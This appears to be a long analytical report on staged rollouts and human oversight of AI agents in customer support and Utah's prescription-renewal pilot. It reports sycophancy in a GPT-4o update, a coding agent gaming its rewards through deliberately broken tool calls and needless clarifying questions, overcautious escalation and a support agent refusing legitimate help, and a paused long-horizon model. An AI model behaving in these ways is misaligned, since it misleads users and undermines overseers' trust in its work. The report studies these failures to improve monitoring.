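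A support service could copy how the study handled guardrails. Each week, the researchers checked every site for complaints and unauthorised offers, using a statistical test designed for repeated checks. They paused the agent at two sites, for a total of five site-days, because of unauthorised discounts. The analysis kept both sites in their original arms, so the pauses counted against the agent.

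### An update that users liked

Guardrails catch only the problems that someone thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was a chat model, and no requests were split off to human staff, but OpenAI had tested the update much as a service would test a revised agent.

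According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in offline evaluations. A small A/B test then compared versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

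The release took two days and finished on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

The A/B test judged the update using the same kind of user ratings that had helped train it. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for this update, and it believes they helped to make the model more agreeable. A model trained to please users will tend to get good ratings from them, and a larger sample would not have fixed this weakness in the test. A support service could have the same problem if it revises its agent to raise satisfaction and then tests it on satisfaction.

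OpenAI also found that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. A service should therefore test the exact combination it plans to release, even if each change has passed its own test.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. For a support service, the equivalent is to let the people who read transcripts hold back a version that has better A/B test results. They will sometimes be wrong, but delaying a good version by a week does little harm.

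### Coding agents that change every few hours or weeks

The more recent *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent on the reactions of live users. Cursor turns those reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the result, as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of the agent's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor has enough users to measure differences this small, but a service with 250 requests a week per version does not.

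Training on live measures also taught the agent to exploit them. At first, Cursor discarded cases in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the rewards.

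Both faults have equivalents in customer support. Discarding broken tool calls is like leaving crashed conversations out of the scores. Analysis by assignment prevents this omission. If the service penalises wrong answers but not endless questions, the developers will tend to pick the version that asks more questions. Tracking how often each version takes an action, such as paying a refund or changing an address, would reveal this.

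A five-hour cycle is also too short to measure late outcomes. If a support team tracks repeat contacts within seven days, more than 30 newer versions will have followed before the results for one version are complete. A support agent should therefore change more slowly.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes Anthropic made to its coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026, which users experienced as a general decline in quality. The first reduced how much the agent reasoned by default, to make it faster. The second contained a bug that made the agent keep losing its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The third added an instruction to keep answers short. Code reviews and automated tests didn't catch the bug, and weeks of internal testing didn't reveal a problem with the instruction.

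The changes reached different users at different times, so the agent seemed to get worse in a vague, inconsistent way, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised longer observation periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce the agent's intelligence.

A support service can make the effects of such overlaps easier to separate by keeping a small group of customers on the last version known to be good while it releases several changes to the rest. If complaints rise in both groups, the cause is probably outside the agent. But comparing the groups would not reliably reveal a small decline. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of offline tests, which showed that the instruction on length had caused a 3% drop. In the nested split,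 detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 live requests per version, or nearly twelve weeks.

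## Release by case count under a regulator: prescription renewals in Utah

An organisation can also give an agent more independence as people check more of its cases, instead of giving it a percentage of requests. Utah does this in a pilot that lets an AI agent renew prescriptions. The agent belongs to Doctronic, which offers health advice through a chatbot and video appointments with doctors. The state announced the pilot in January 2026 and called it the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

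Utah normally requires a licensed professional to authorise a renewal. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend such rules for a company so the state can collect data on how well the technology works. Doctronic reports to the office every month, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

### What the agent may renew

The agent may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Its list of about 190 drugs ranges from vitamin C to blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. It does include metformin, a diabetes drug, and statins, although the memo says that kidney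 tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins.

A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The agent compares this with the patient's dispensing records, which are held by a service called Surescripts. It then asks whether the drug still works, what side effects the patient has noticed, what else they take and what has changed in their health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it prepares one for the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI.

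The agent must refer the case to a physician if:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
- The patient's information is contradictory, or the case is too complex or falls outside the guidelines.
- The patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing a complication.
- The patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

If the agent can't confirm the patient's identity or read the label, it gives the patient a technical support address instead. Results that cover only renewals and referrals would leave out these patients, some of whom may go without their medicine.

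### Three phases, counted in patients

The contract, which the parties signed in October 2025, is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It sets three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
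| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

Phase 1 is approval mode, and the agent first acts alone in Phase 2. The agreement requires physicians to review every Phase 2 case afterward but sets no deadline. The state has since said that these reviews must happen soon after the agent issues the prescription. The delay matters because a patient could collect the tablets the same afternoon. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Phase 2 as a check on 10% of cases, which contradicts the agreement.

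Published accounts also disagree about the first threshold, which the agreement sets at the first 250 patients in total. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relies on reporting by Politico, gives 250 prescriptions per drug class. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, also gives 250 renewals per class. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so a threshold for each class would require at least 2,250 reviewed renewals. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state could still adopt this stricter rule.

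One patient can also account for several renewals. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Four hundred renewals for 250 patients would be weaker evidence than 400 renewals for 400 patients, because a fact the agent missed about one patient could cause errors in all of that patient's renewals.

Even after 250 cases, Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase 2 can start, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement lists what Doctronic has to measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but it gives no pass mark. The state could therefore allow or refuse Phase 2 if physicians agreed with the agent 85% of the time.

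### How a case count differs from a percentage

Under Utah's rule, physicians review Phase 1 renewals before they go through. If reviews fall behind, renewals wait, and the agent isn't allowed to work more independently until the physicians catch up. In a percentage split, by contrast, the support service sends the agent its 500 requests a week whether or not anyone reads the transcripts.

Phase 2 limits the expected harm by limiting the number of patients to 1,000. If the agent makes a serious error with 1% of them, the state should expect about ten such errors, however quickly the patients arrive. Phase 3 has no such limit. At the same error rate, 20,000 patients would mean about 200 serious errors, so a cap on monthly volume would still be useful there.

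A phase that ends after a set number of cases can also end before problems show up. The support service would reach 250 requests within a few hours, long before most complaints could arrive. Harm from a drug that a patient should have stopped taking may take months to appear. Utah has moved slowly in practice, but the agreement sets no minimum length for a phase. A support service that copied the method should add one.

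The larger weakness is that everyone who uses the pilot gets the agent, so the state can't compare these patients with similar people who renewed through a doctor. In its memo, the policy office acknowledges that the patients select themselves in unknown ways. It also argues that in ordinary renewals, a covering clinician often approves a queue of requests with little individual review. If so, the agent could make some mistakes and still be safer than usual care, but the pilot can't show this. The state could get the comparison by sending a random group of eligible patients straight to physicians, who would take the history themselves.

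### The first results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. For every 1,000 cases, the published percentages work out as follows:

| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Cases per 1,000 |
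|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the agent | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was too cautious | 87 |

Neither outlet gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 cases, the agent would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the 91% would run from about 86% to 94%. With 100 cases, the interval would run from about 82% to 96%.

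The results suggest the agent can tell simple cases from difficult ones. If "too cautious" means the physician would have renewed the prescription, physicians would have renewed 91% of the cases the agent approved and only 31% of those it escalated. An agent that approved everything would have matched the physicians in about 74% of cases.

When the first physician disagreed with a recommendation to renew, the reason was missing information, such as a recent laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the case and usually agreed with the agent. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raises agreement from 91% to 97%. This method can only raise the figure, because the second physician saw only the disputed cases. A second physician who checked the other 655 would probably have questioned some of them.

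Utah officials report in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible standard, since no agent can match every doctor when doctors differ. But the slides give no figures, and measuring agreement between doctors properly would require two doctors to independently review the same randomly chosen cases.

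The reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own employees or contractors, so they were judging a product their company wants to release. They also relied on information the agent had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a recent fall, a physician reading its notes might not think of that either. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 doctors and medical students, argued in a June letter to the licensing board that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It wants independent evaluations of whether the agent misses clinically significant problems. Outside physicians could check this by interviewing a random sample of patients without seeing the agent's notes.

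Better information might reduce the disagreements more than a better model would. Surescripts records which drugs a patient collected, while a full health record can include test results, hospital discharges and a doctor's reason for stopping a drug. The office considered requiring access to such records, or a free video appointment, before any renewal. It recommended only that Doctronic offer these options and record why patients decline, because a strict rule would exclude many people with no regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah's adults. This compromise is reasonable if physicians check every renewal, but it looks weaker for Phase 2, when the agent would act on the incomplete record by itself.

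### What 250 patients can prove

By the rule of three, if 250 patients were processed without a serious error, the upper bound on the true error rate would still be about 1.2%. The bound for renewal recommendations may be higher, because the agreement counts patients "processed through the system", which could include those the agent escalates. If each patient made one request and the agent recommended renewal for 72%, Phase 1 would test only 180 recommendations, and the bound would be about 1.7%.

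The 9% disagreement rate is a poor substitute for an error rate. A physician may ask for a blood test that turns out normal, so the renewal would have been harmless, and an agreed decision can still be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that about three months in, Doctronic had rated its reported disagreements on a published scale and none went above "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a physician had approved every renewal, so this is weak evidence about the agent alone.

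As a rough estimate for Phase 2, suppose the disagreement rates stay the same and each patient makes one request. Among the next 1,000 patients, the agent would then issue about 65 renewals that the first physician would have held back for more information. The second physician would also have held back about 22 of these. Most of the 65 might do no harm, but physicians would find them only after the prescriptions had gone out.

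If Phases 1 and 2 both passed without a serious error, the bound would fall to about 0.24%. From then on, physicians would read so few cases that rare errors could continue for a long time. If the agent handled 2,000 renewals a month and made a serious error in one of every 1,000, physicians reading a random 5% would see one of these errors about every ten months. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation, which would help if it catches errors the agent misses.

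Changes to the agent would weaken the evidence further. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more of the cases it now escalates too cautiously. The renewals physicians have already checked include few borderline cases like these. The policy office has said it isn't in a hurry to reduce this caution. If Doctronic changes the threshold, the state should at least return those cases to Phase 1.

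### One total for very different drugs

Two hundred and fifty patients spread over 190 drugs is an average of between one and two patients per drug. Even if the patients were spread evenly over nine drug classes, each class would have about 28, and finding no errors in 28 patients is still consistent with a true error rate of about 10%.

Suppose ten of the 250 patients take blood thinners and the agent makes a serious error with 10% of such patients, perhaps because it doesn't ask about bleeding properly. There is a 35% chance that it makes no serious error with any of these ten. If the other 240 renewals are also sound, the overall result looks excellent, and the agent moves on to Phase 2 for every drug at once.

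In its own memo, the office treats some drugs as much riskier than others. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, along with similar drugs. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, it proposed asking about bleeding before every renewal, sending any positive answer to a physician, and requiring an appointment after about 90 days. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would have to see a physician by day 60. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a recent blood test on file.

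These safeguards reduce the risk but don't supply the missing evidence. The threshold that Becker's Hospital Review and Dinsmore described would have been better for the riskier classes, although 250 reviews of vitamin C and similar supplements would waste physicians' time. A compromise would be to pool the low-risk drugs and count reviews separately for blood thinners, heart drugs and steroids. T-Tech did something similar in customer support by keeping groups of requests with too few examples in the copilot phase.

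### The licensing board asks for a suspension

In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and they objected to treating renewals as routine. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

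The state refused the next day. Officials said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They also said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and they invited the board to examine the data and help assess future pilots.

The reply is a good argument against an emergency suspension during Phase 1 if the reviewers are careful. It is less persuasive about the later phases, where the agent would do what the board objects to. The American College of Physicians made this distinction in June when it acknowledged the current reviews but urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety.

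In its memo, the office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company couldn't be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for claims about renewals. Otherwise, a harmed patient might have had to fight those terms in court, and Doctronic would have had less financial reason to prevent errors. The state's slides list clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

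### The pilot's status and Utah's newer agreements

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase 1 about seven months after launch, and that the state had started an independent review. The state doesn't appear to have published the review's findings or announced a move to Phase 2. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. In early November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list. The state's undated slides mention only one dropped drug.

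The agreement's 12 months ended in late October 2026 unless the office granted the one extension the agreement allows, which can last up to a year. There seems to be no public announcement of an extension. Without an extension, Doctronic would have lost its exemption before the agent had renewed any prescriptions alone.

In October, Utah approved another pilot that uses case counts, in which an agent from Nolla Health prescribes eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that physicians will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then check at least 10% each month. Even if physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3%. But the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a smaller count is easier to defend than it would be for blood thinners. Nolla also met the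 licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

A second new pilot, from August AI, is closer to Doctronic's. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the company's agent will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults. Prescribers will review the renewals in advance at first, and afterwards in later phases. HealthDay reports that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state's expanded programme will include outside evaluators, which could help the state rely less on companies to judge their own agents.

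Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets specific numbers of patients and reviews for the kind of gradual rollout Singapore's framework recommends, but it doesn't set a pass mark. It could have defined a serious error in advance and required, for example, no such errors in Phase 1 and a minimum number of patients in each high-risk class.

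## What companies report from staged rollouts, and where they went wrong

The public can read Utah's agreement with Doctronic because a state signed it. A company that releases an agent on its own chooses what to publish, and can end a failed pilot without reporting it. Suppose twenty companies each test an agent that is exactly as good as their staff. About ten will find the agent slightly ahead by chance, and those ten have the most reason to publish their results.

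Salesforce sells the agent it describes, and the suppliers Sierra and Regal benefit when their customers Virgin Media O2 and eHealth praise their agents. None of the four companies below appears to have published a randomised comparison with staff. Companies have little reason to invent embarrassing mistakes, so these accounts are more useful on faults than on successes.

| | Salesforce | Virgin Media O2 | eHealth | T-Mobile (US) |
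|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Autumn 2024 | September 2026 | February 2025 | AI push from 2024 |
| First share | 10% of signed-in users | A "small proportion" of all calls | Apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished |
| Who gets the agent | Users who choose it | Callers with selected broadband faults | Callers asking about Medicare plans | Apparently unpublished |
| Measures named | Resolution, escalation, response time, volume | Call monitoring, customer feedback | Purchases, customer ratings | Number of conversations |
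| Pace | Four-week plan, then faster | Gradual, with no dates | In use for the autumn 2025 rush | Half of calls by May 2026 |

### Salesforce's corrections and its change of pace

Salesforce's first week produced fewer than 150 conversations, and its team read them all. With 150 conversations, a fault that affects one in 100 has a 78% chance of appearing at least once. Salesforce describes several faults from the early weeks besides the confusion over "live chat":

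- The agent recommended a competitor's product. The team told it not to discuss competitors, and it then refused to help a customer connect Microsoft Teams. The team replaced the ban with an instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest.
- Asked about a recent software update, the agent cited release notes from 2018. The team deleted articles that nobody had used for a year.
- The agent couldn't answer developers' harder questions, because nobody had given it the technical documents.
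- It sounded like a manual and showed no sympathy, so the company later hired a conversation designer.

The Microsoft Teams case shows how a fix can cause a new problem. Rerunning old questions after each edit would have caught it only if one of those questions mentioned a competitor's product for an innocent reason. The replacement instruction is also risky, because Salesforce's interest and the customer's may differ when a customer asks whether a cheaper plan would do. A scorecard of resolutions and escalations wouldn't show whose interest the agent had served. Deleting unused articles is risky too, since an article about a rare fault can go unread for a year and still hold the only correct answer when the fault returns.

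A few weeks after launch, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told the team it was being too conservative. The company says mistakes had become rare by then, but doesn't say how rare. The team dropped the slow schedule and began planning in days and weeks.

Ten months after launch, the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week. At the first week's rate, opening it to every signed-in user would have produced fewer than 1,500 a week, so most of the growth must have come from something else, such as more visitors seeing the agent or more of them choosing it. A team that had used the percentage of users to decide how many transcript readers it needed would have needed at least 30 times as many.

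Salesforce reports a resolution rate of about 85%, which leaves about 6,750 conversations a week unresolved. It doesn't define "resolution" or say how often staff resolve the same questions. A senior director said in the same account that AI had not reduced his need for staff. But in September 2025, Benioff said on a podcast that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce had nearly a year of live results to draw on by then, but outsiders can't check whether those results justified a cut that large.

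### Virgin Media O2 starts with routine faults

Virgin Media O2, a British broadband and mobile operator, used an eligibility filter, choosing its AI agent's first calls by topic. Jackson (2026), in *Virgin Media O2 UK launch a new AI voice agent*, reports that the agent takes selected broadband fault calls, which make up a small proportion of all calls, and that the company will gradually add other issues. The company hasn't said whether the agent gets every eligible call or only some. If it gets them all, staff handle no similar calls to compare against.

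Callers can still ask for a person, and Virgin Media O2's team will monitor all of the AI agent's calls, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (19-25 Sept 2026)* (2026). If that means people listen to each call, a five-minute call takes five minutes of somebody's time, so the company can do this only while call volume is small. Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls* describes the release as a trial and reports that, according to Sierra's chief executive, Bret Taylor, the operator wanted to learn from it before expanding. EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026) notes that a month later the company had neither published results nor set a date for doing so.

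TelecomTV reports that the parent company, Liberty Global, signed a three-year partnership with Sierra before the results of the British trial were in. The deal covers four countries and about 80 million customer connections. Such a contract need not fix the agent's share of calls, but it makes a finding that the agent isn't good enough more awkward.

Twelve days after the launch, the operator announced a team of 150 staff in Newcastle for customers who have to call again (Jackson, 2026, *Virgin Media O2 create new team in Newcastle*). This could help the trial, because repeat calls are one of the best signs of a false resolution and the new team could record whether the AI agent took the first call. But it also spoils any before-and-after comparison, because a fall in repeat calls this winter could be due to either the voice agent or the Newcastle team. Randomly sending some of the eligible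 fault calls to staff would solve this, provided the Newcastle team treated repeat callers from both groups alike.

On 3 November, 40 days after the launch, Virgin Media O2 said it would cut its wage bill by 30%. CNA's *Virgin Media O2 to cut thousands of jobs, halt UK fibre expansion* reports that most of the reduction will come from roles that don't deal with customers. For now, the company can probably return its fault calls to staff, and the Newcastle team adds some capacity. The danger comes later, because the company wants the staff savings within two years and expects AI tools to do more of its customer service, according to Eastern Eye's *Virgin Media O2 plans thousands of job cuts in £800m cost-saving drive*. If managers have promised those savings to investors, they will have to weigh a bad result from the agent against a financial target.

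### eHealth and a 54-day season

eHealth, an American insurance marketplace, gets most of its calls when people on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, can change their plans. Vartabedian (2026), in *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent*, puts this period at about 54 days a year. The company used to hire and train hundreds of people within weeks, and callers could still wait for hours, according to destinationCRM's *eHealth Gives Callers the Regal Treatment*. Its voice agent, Alice, now asks the screening questions and transfers suitable callers to licensed staff. As in the hiring experiment, a person takes over before the important decision.

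eHealth began with a limited pilot in February 2025, well outside the autumn rush. It found that Alice answered efficiently but coldly, so it made her more patient and sympathetic. It also shortened the long disclaimers and moved them later in the call, because callers were hanging up. That change needs a guardrail metric, such as the share of transferred callers who have heard every required statement, since fewer hang-ups alone would make the edit look like a pure gain.

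Alice also handles calls about the death of a spouse and triggers the removal of the deceased from eHealth's contact lists. If the software removed the surviving spouse by mistake, that customer would stop hearing from the company. Few customers would complain about this, so someone would have to check the records to find the error.

The published results for Alice differ. destinationCRM reports a purchase rate 27% higher than that of human staff. eHealth's *Open Enrollment Recap* (2026), which covers the autumn 2025 season, reports that 24.8% of the people Alice helped enrolled in a plan, compared with 22.3% of those who spoke to human screeners. That is a relative gain of 11%. The two figures may cover different periods or count different purchases.

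eHealth's release doesn't mention random assignment, and waiting times alone could distort the comparison. Suppose 1,000 people call each line. Alice answers at once and 248 enrol. On the human line, 200 callers give up waiting, and 22.3% of the remaining 800 enrol, which makes 178. Counting only answered calls would then understate the benefit of using Alice, because the impatient callers have vanished from the human figure. But much of that benefit would come from a shorter queue, which more staff could also have provided. If eHealth instead sent complicated callers to people, the published gap would flatter Alice.

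The season also makes a rollback difficult. A company that discovers a fault in November can't recruit and train hundreds of people before the season ends in early December, so it has to decide how many to hire before seeing the agent under that year's full load. The cautious choice for the first autumn is to hire nearly as many people as usual and accept that some will be idle.

### T-Mobile's half of all calls

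At a conference in May 2026, T-Mobile's director of AI engineering said that voice AI answers half of the American operator's customer service calls. *'There Were a Lot of Naysayers'* (Shibu, 2026) also reports more than 200,000 AI conversations a day. The article's summary uses "handles" instead of "answers", which could mean that the AI also finishes those calls. If T-Mobile's agent finished 35% of the calls it answered, as Alibaba's did, it would finish 17.5% of all calls, and staff would still be involved in the rest. T-Mobile's real figure could be far higher or lower.

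The speaker didn't give the starting share, the steps or any measure of whether callers' problems were solved, so T-Mobile's example doesn't show how fast a ramp should be. When the company launched its chatbot, it blocked screenshots so that customers couldn't post bad answers on Reddit, but the chief executive overruled this. Public complaints are a crude but free form of monitoring, and customers need a copy of the answer if the company later disputes what its agent promised.

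T-Mobile's Czech sister company has described its stages more clearly, though without numbers. Channeltrends' *T-Mobile nasazuje AI hlasového asistenta. Pomůže s vyúčtováním i roamingem* reports that employees tested the voice agent first, followed in July 2026 by customers with questions about bills or services. The company will decide whether to add topics and customers based on the results, which it calls promising. It has not said which result would stop the expansion, so this condition means little.

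The British regulator Ofcom's review, *Consumers using AI to help manage their telecoms services*, found that telecoms companies are generally cautious and restrict what their AI applications may do. That description fits Virgin Media O2 better than T-Mobile, where AI already handles too large a share of calls for the company to be cautious by keeping the number low.

### How common live testing and human review are

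Surveys avoid some of the bias in success stories because respondents can answer without going through their company's press office. *Measuring Agents in Production*, the survey in which 74% relied on human checking, drew on 306 practitioners and 20 in-depth interviews with deployment teams. Only 86 of the practitioners surveyed worked on agents in deployment. The 74% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points if all 86 answered the question about checking and were a random sample. They were probably not a random sample, since people who fill in a long technical survey about agents are likely to be unusually interested in them.

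The survey also found that teams get reliability from the design of the whole system rather than from better algorithms. This supports working on routing, permissions and review, which a support service controls, instead of waiting for a better model.

A more recent contact-centre survey asked broader questions. EconoTimes reports that the software company MaxContact questioned 300 British contact-centre decision-makers in September and October 2025. Two-thirds said their organisations were using or piloting AI, and 52.6% said workloads had risen over the past year, up from 42% in the previous survey. As EconoTimes notes, these answers don't show that AI raised the workload. The survey also groups companies using AI with those piloting it, so a company that had tested AI on ten calls would be in the same group as T-Mobile.

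Neither the 74% nor the two-thirds measures how many organisations randomly divide live requests between an agent and people. A company can have staff read every transcript without keeping a human arm, or run a pilot without recording false resolutions. The share that does a good job of both keeping a human arm and recording false resolutions is probably much smaller than either figure.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

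The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, matched human staff on customer satisfaction and cut repeat enquiries by 25%. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

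Klarna kept its AI agent but changed its mind about how many staff to keep alongside it, though news reports often treat the change as a retreat from AI. Klarna may have misread its early satisfaction figure. The agent took two-thirds of chats, probably the easier ones. If so, an agent that only matched staff on satisfaction did worse than staff would have done on the same chats.

Klarna largely stopped hiring in late 2023, before the assistant had produced any of these results, and it relied heavily on outside contractors for customer service. The number of people doing this work could therefore shrink without layoffs or any single decision that someone might have questioned. When managers decided that quality was too low, they had to recruit more people.

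In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. In August it withdrew the cuts, apologised and admitted that it had not adequately considered whether it still needed the roles. The Finance Sector Union, which had taken the bank to the workplace tribunal, said that calls were rising, the bank was offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones.

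According to the union, the bank had claimed that the bot removed 2,000 calls a week. Even if it did, 2,000 calls seem too few to account for 45 jobs. At 35 hours a week, 45 people work 1,575 hours, so each call would have had to take 47 minutes to fill their time. At 13 minutes each, about the average at HMRC, 2,000 calls take some 430 hours, or a full week's work for 12 people. Allowing for breaks and quiet periods might raise that to 20 people. The staff may also have had other duties, in which case the drop in calls would justify even fewer of the cuts.

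Both companies cut staff, or planned to, based on early evidence. The bank's mistake did less damage because the bank reversed its decision within weeks, while it could still offer people their old jobs. Other companies can leave themselves time to change course by waiting through at least one busy period, and checking whether staff hours have fallen, before they remove any roles.

### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

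Counting customers or requests worked reasonably well in these cases because each call is short, but it works badly for an agent that runs for hours on one task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes such a case. The company gave limited internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused access after the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured.

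OpenAI used the failures to build new tests and to train the model to behave better over long tasks. It added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control. Then it restored limited access. A good customer service rollback follows the same order. Because only some people at the company had access, the pause left no customers waiting.

By the usual measure, the release was cautious. But the number of users leaves out most of the exposure:

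expected harmful actions = users × tasks per user × actions per task × chance of harm per action

If a support agent handles 250 requests with four actions each, it takes 1,000 actions. If 20 employees each give a long-running model five tasks of 1,000 actions, it takes 100,000. At a rate of one harmful action in 10,000, the support agent would be expected to cause 0.1 harmful actions and the long-running model ten, although the latter has far fewer users and tasks. A single long task has a 9.5% chance of including at least one harmful action, compared with 0.04% for a support request.

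These numbers are based on the assumption that each action is independent. In a long task it often isn't, because the model builds on its earlier steps and may keep trying after it has failed. For example, a mistaken belief in the first hour could affect everything the model does in the next five. OpenAI similarly says that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

An agent's record of handling short requests without harm is therefore weak evidence that it will handle long tasks safely. If it has taken 1,000 actions without causing harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful actions is about 0.3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, a task with 1,000 actions would include three harmful ones on average.

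Monitoring also has to cover patterns across many actions, as well as single steps. For example, a support service might ask its agent to merge duplicate customer records overnight. Each merge would use a permitted tool and look plausible, because the two records share a surname and an address. Only someone who read fifty in a row would notice that the agent was merging parents with their adult children. T-Tech's critic could approve every merge, because it scores one proposed action at a time.

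For work like this, the service should limit how many changes its agent can make, as well as how many tasks it takes on. If the agent has to stop after 50 merges in each job until a person has checked them, 20 overnight jobs can make at most 1,000 wrong merges before anyone looks. Without that limit, one job could work through the whole database and still count as only one request in the agent's logged share.
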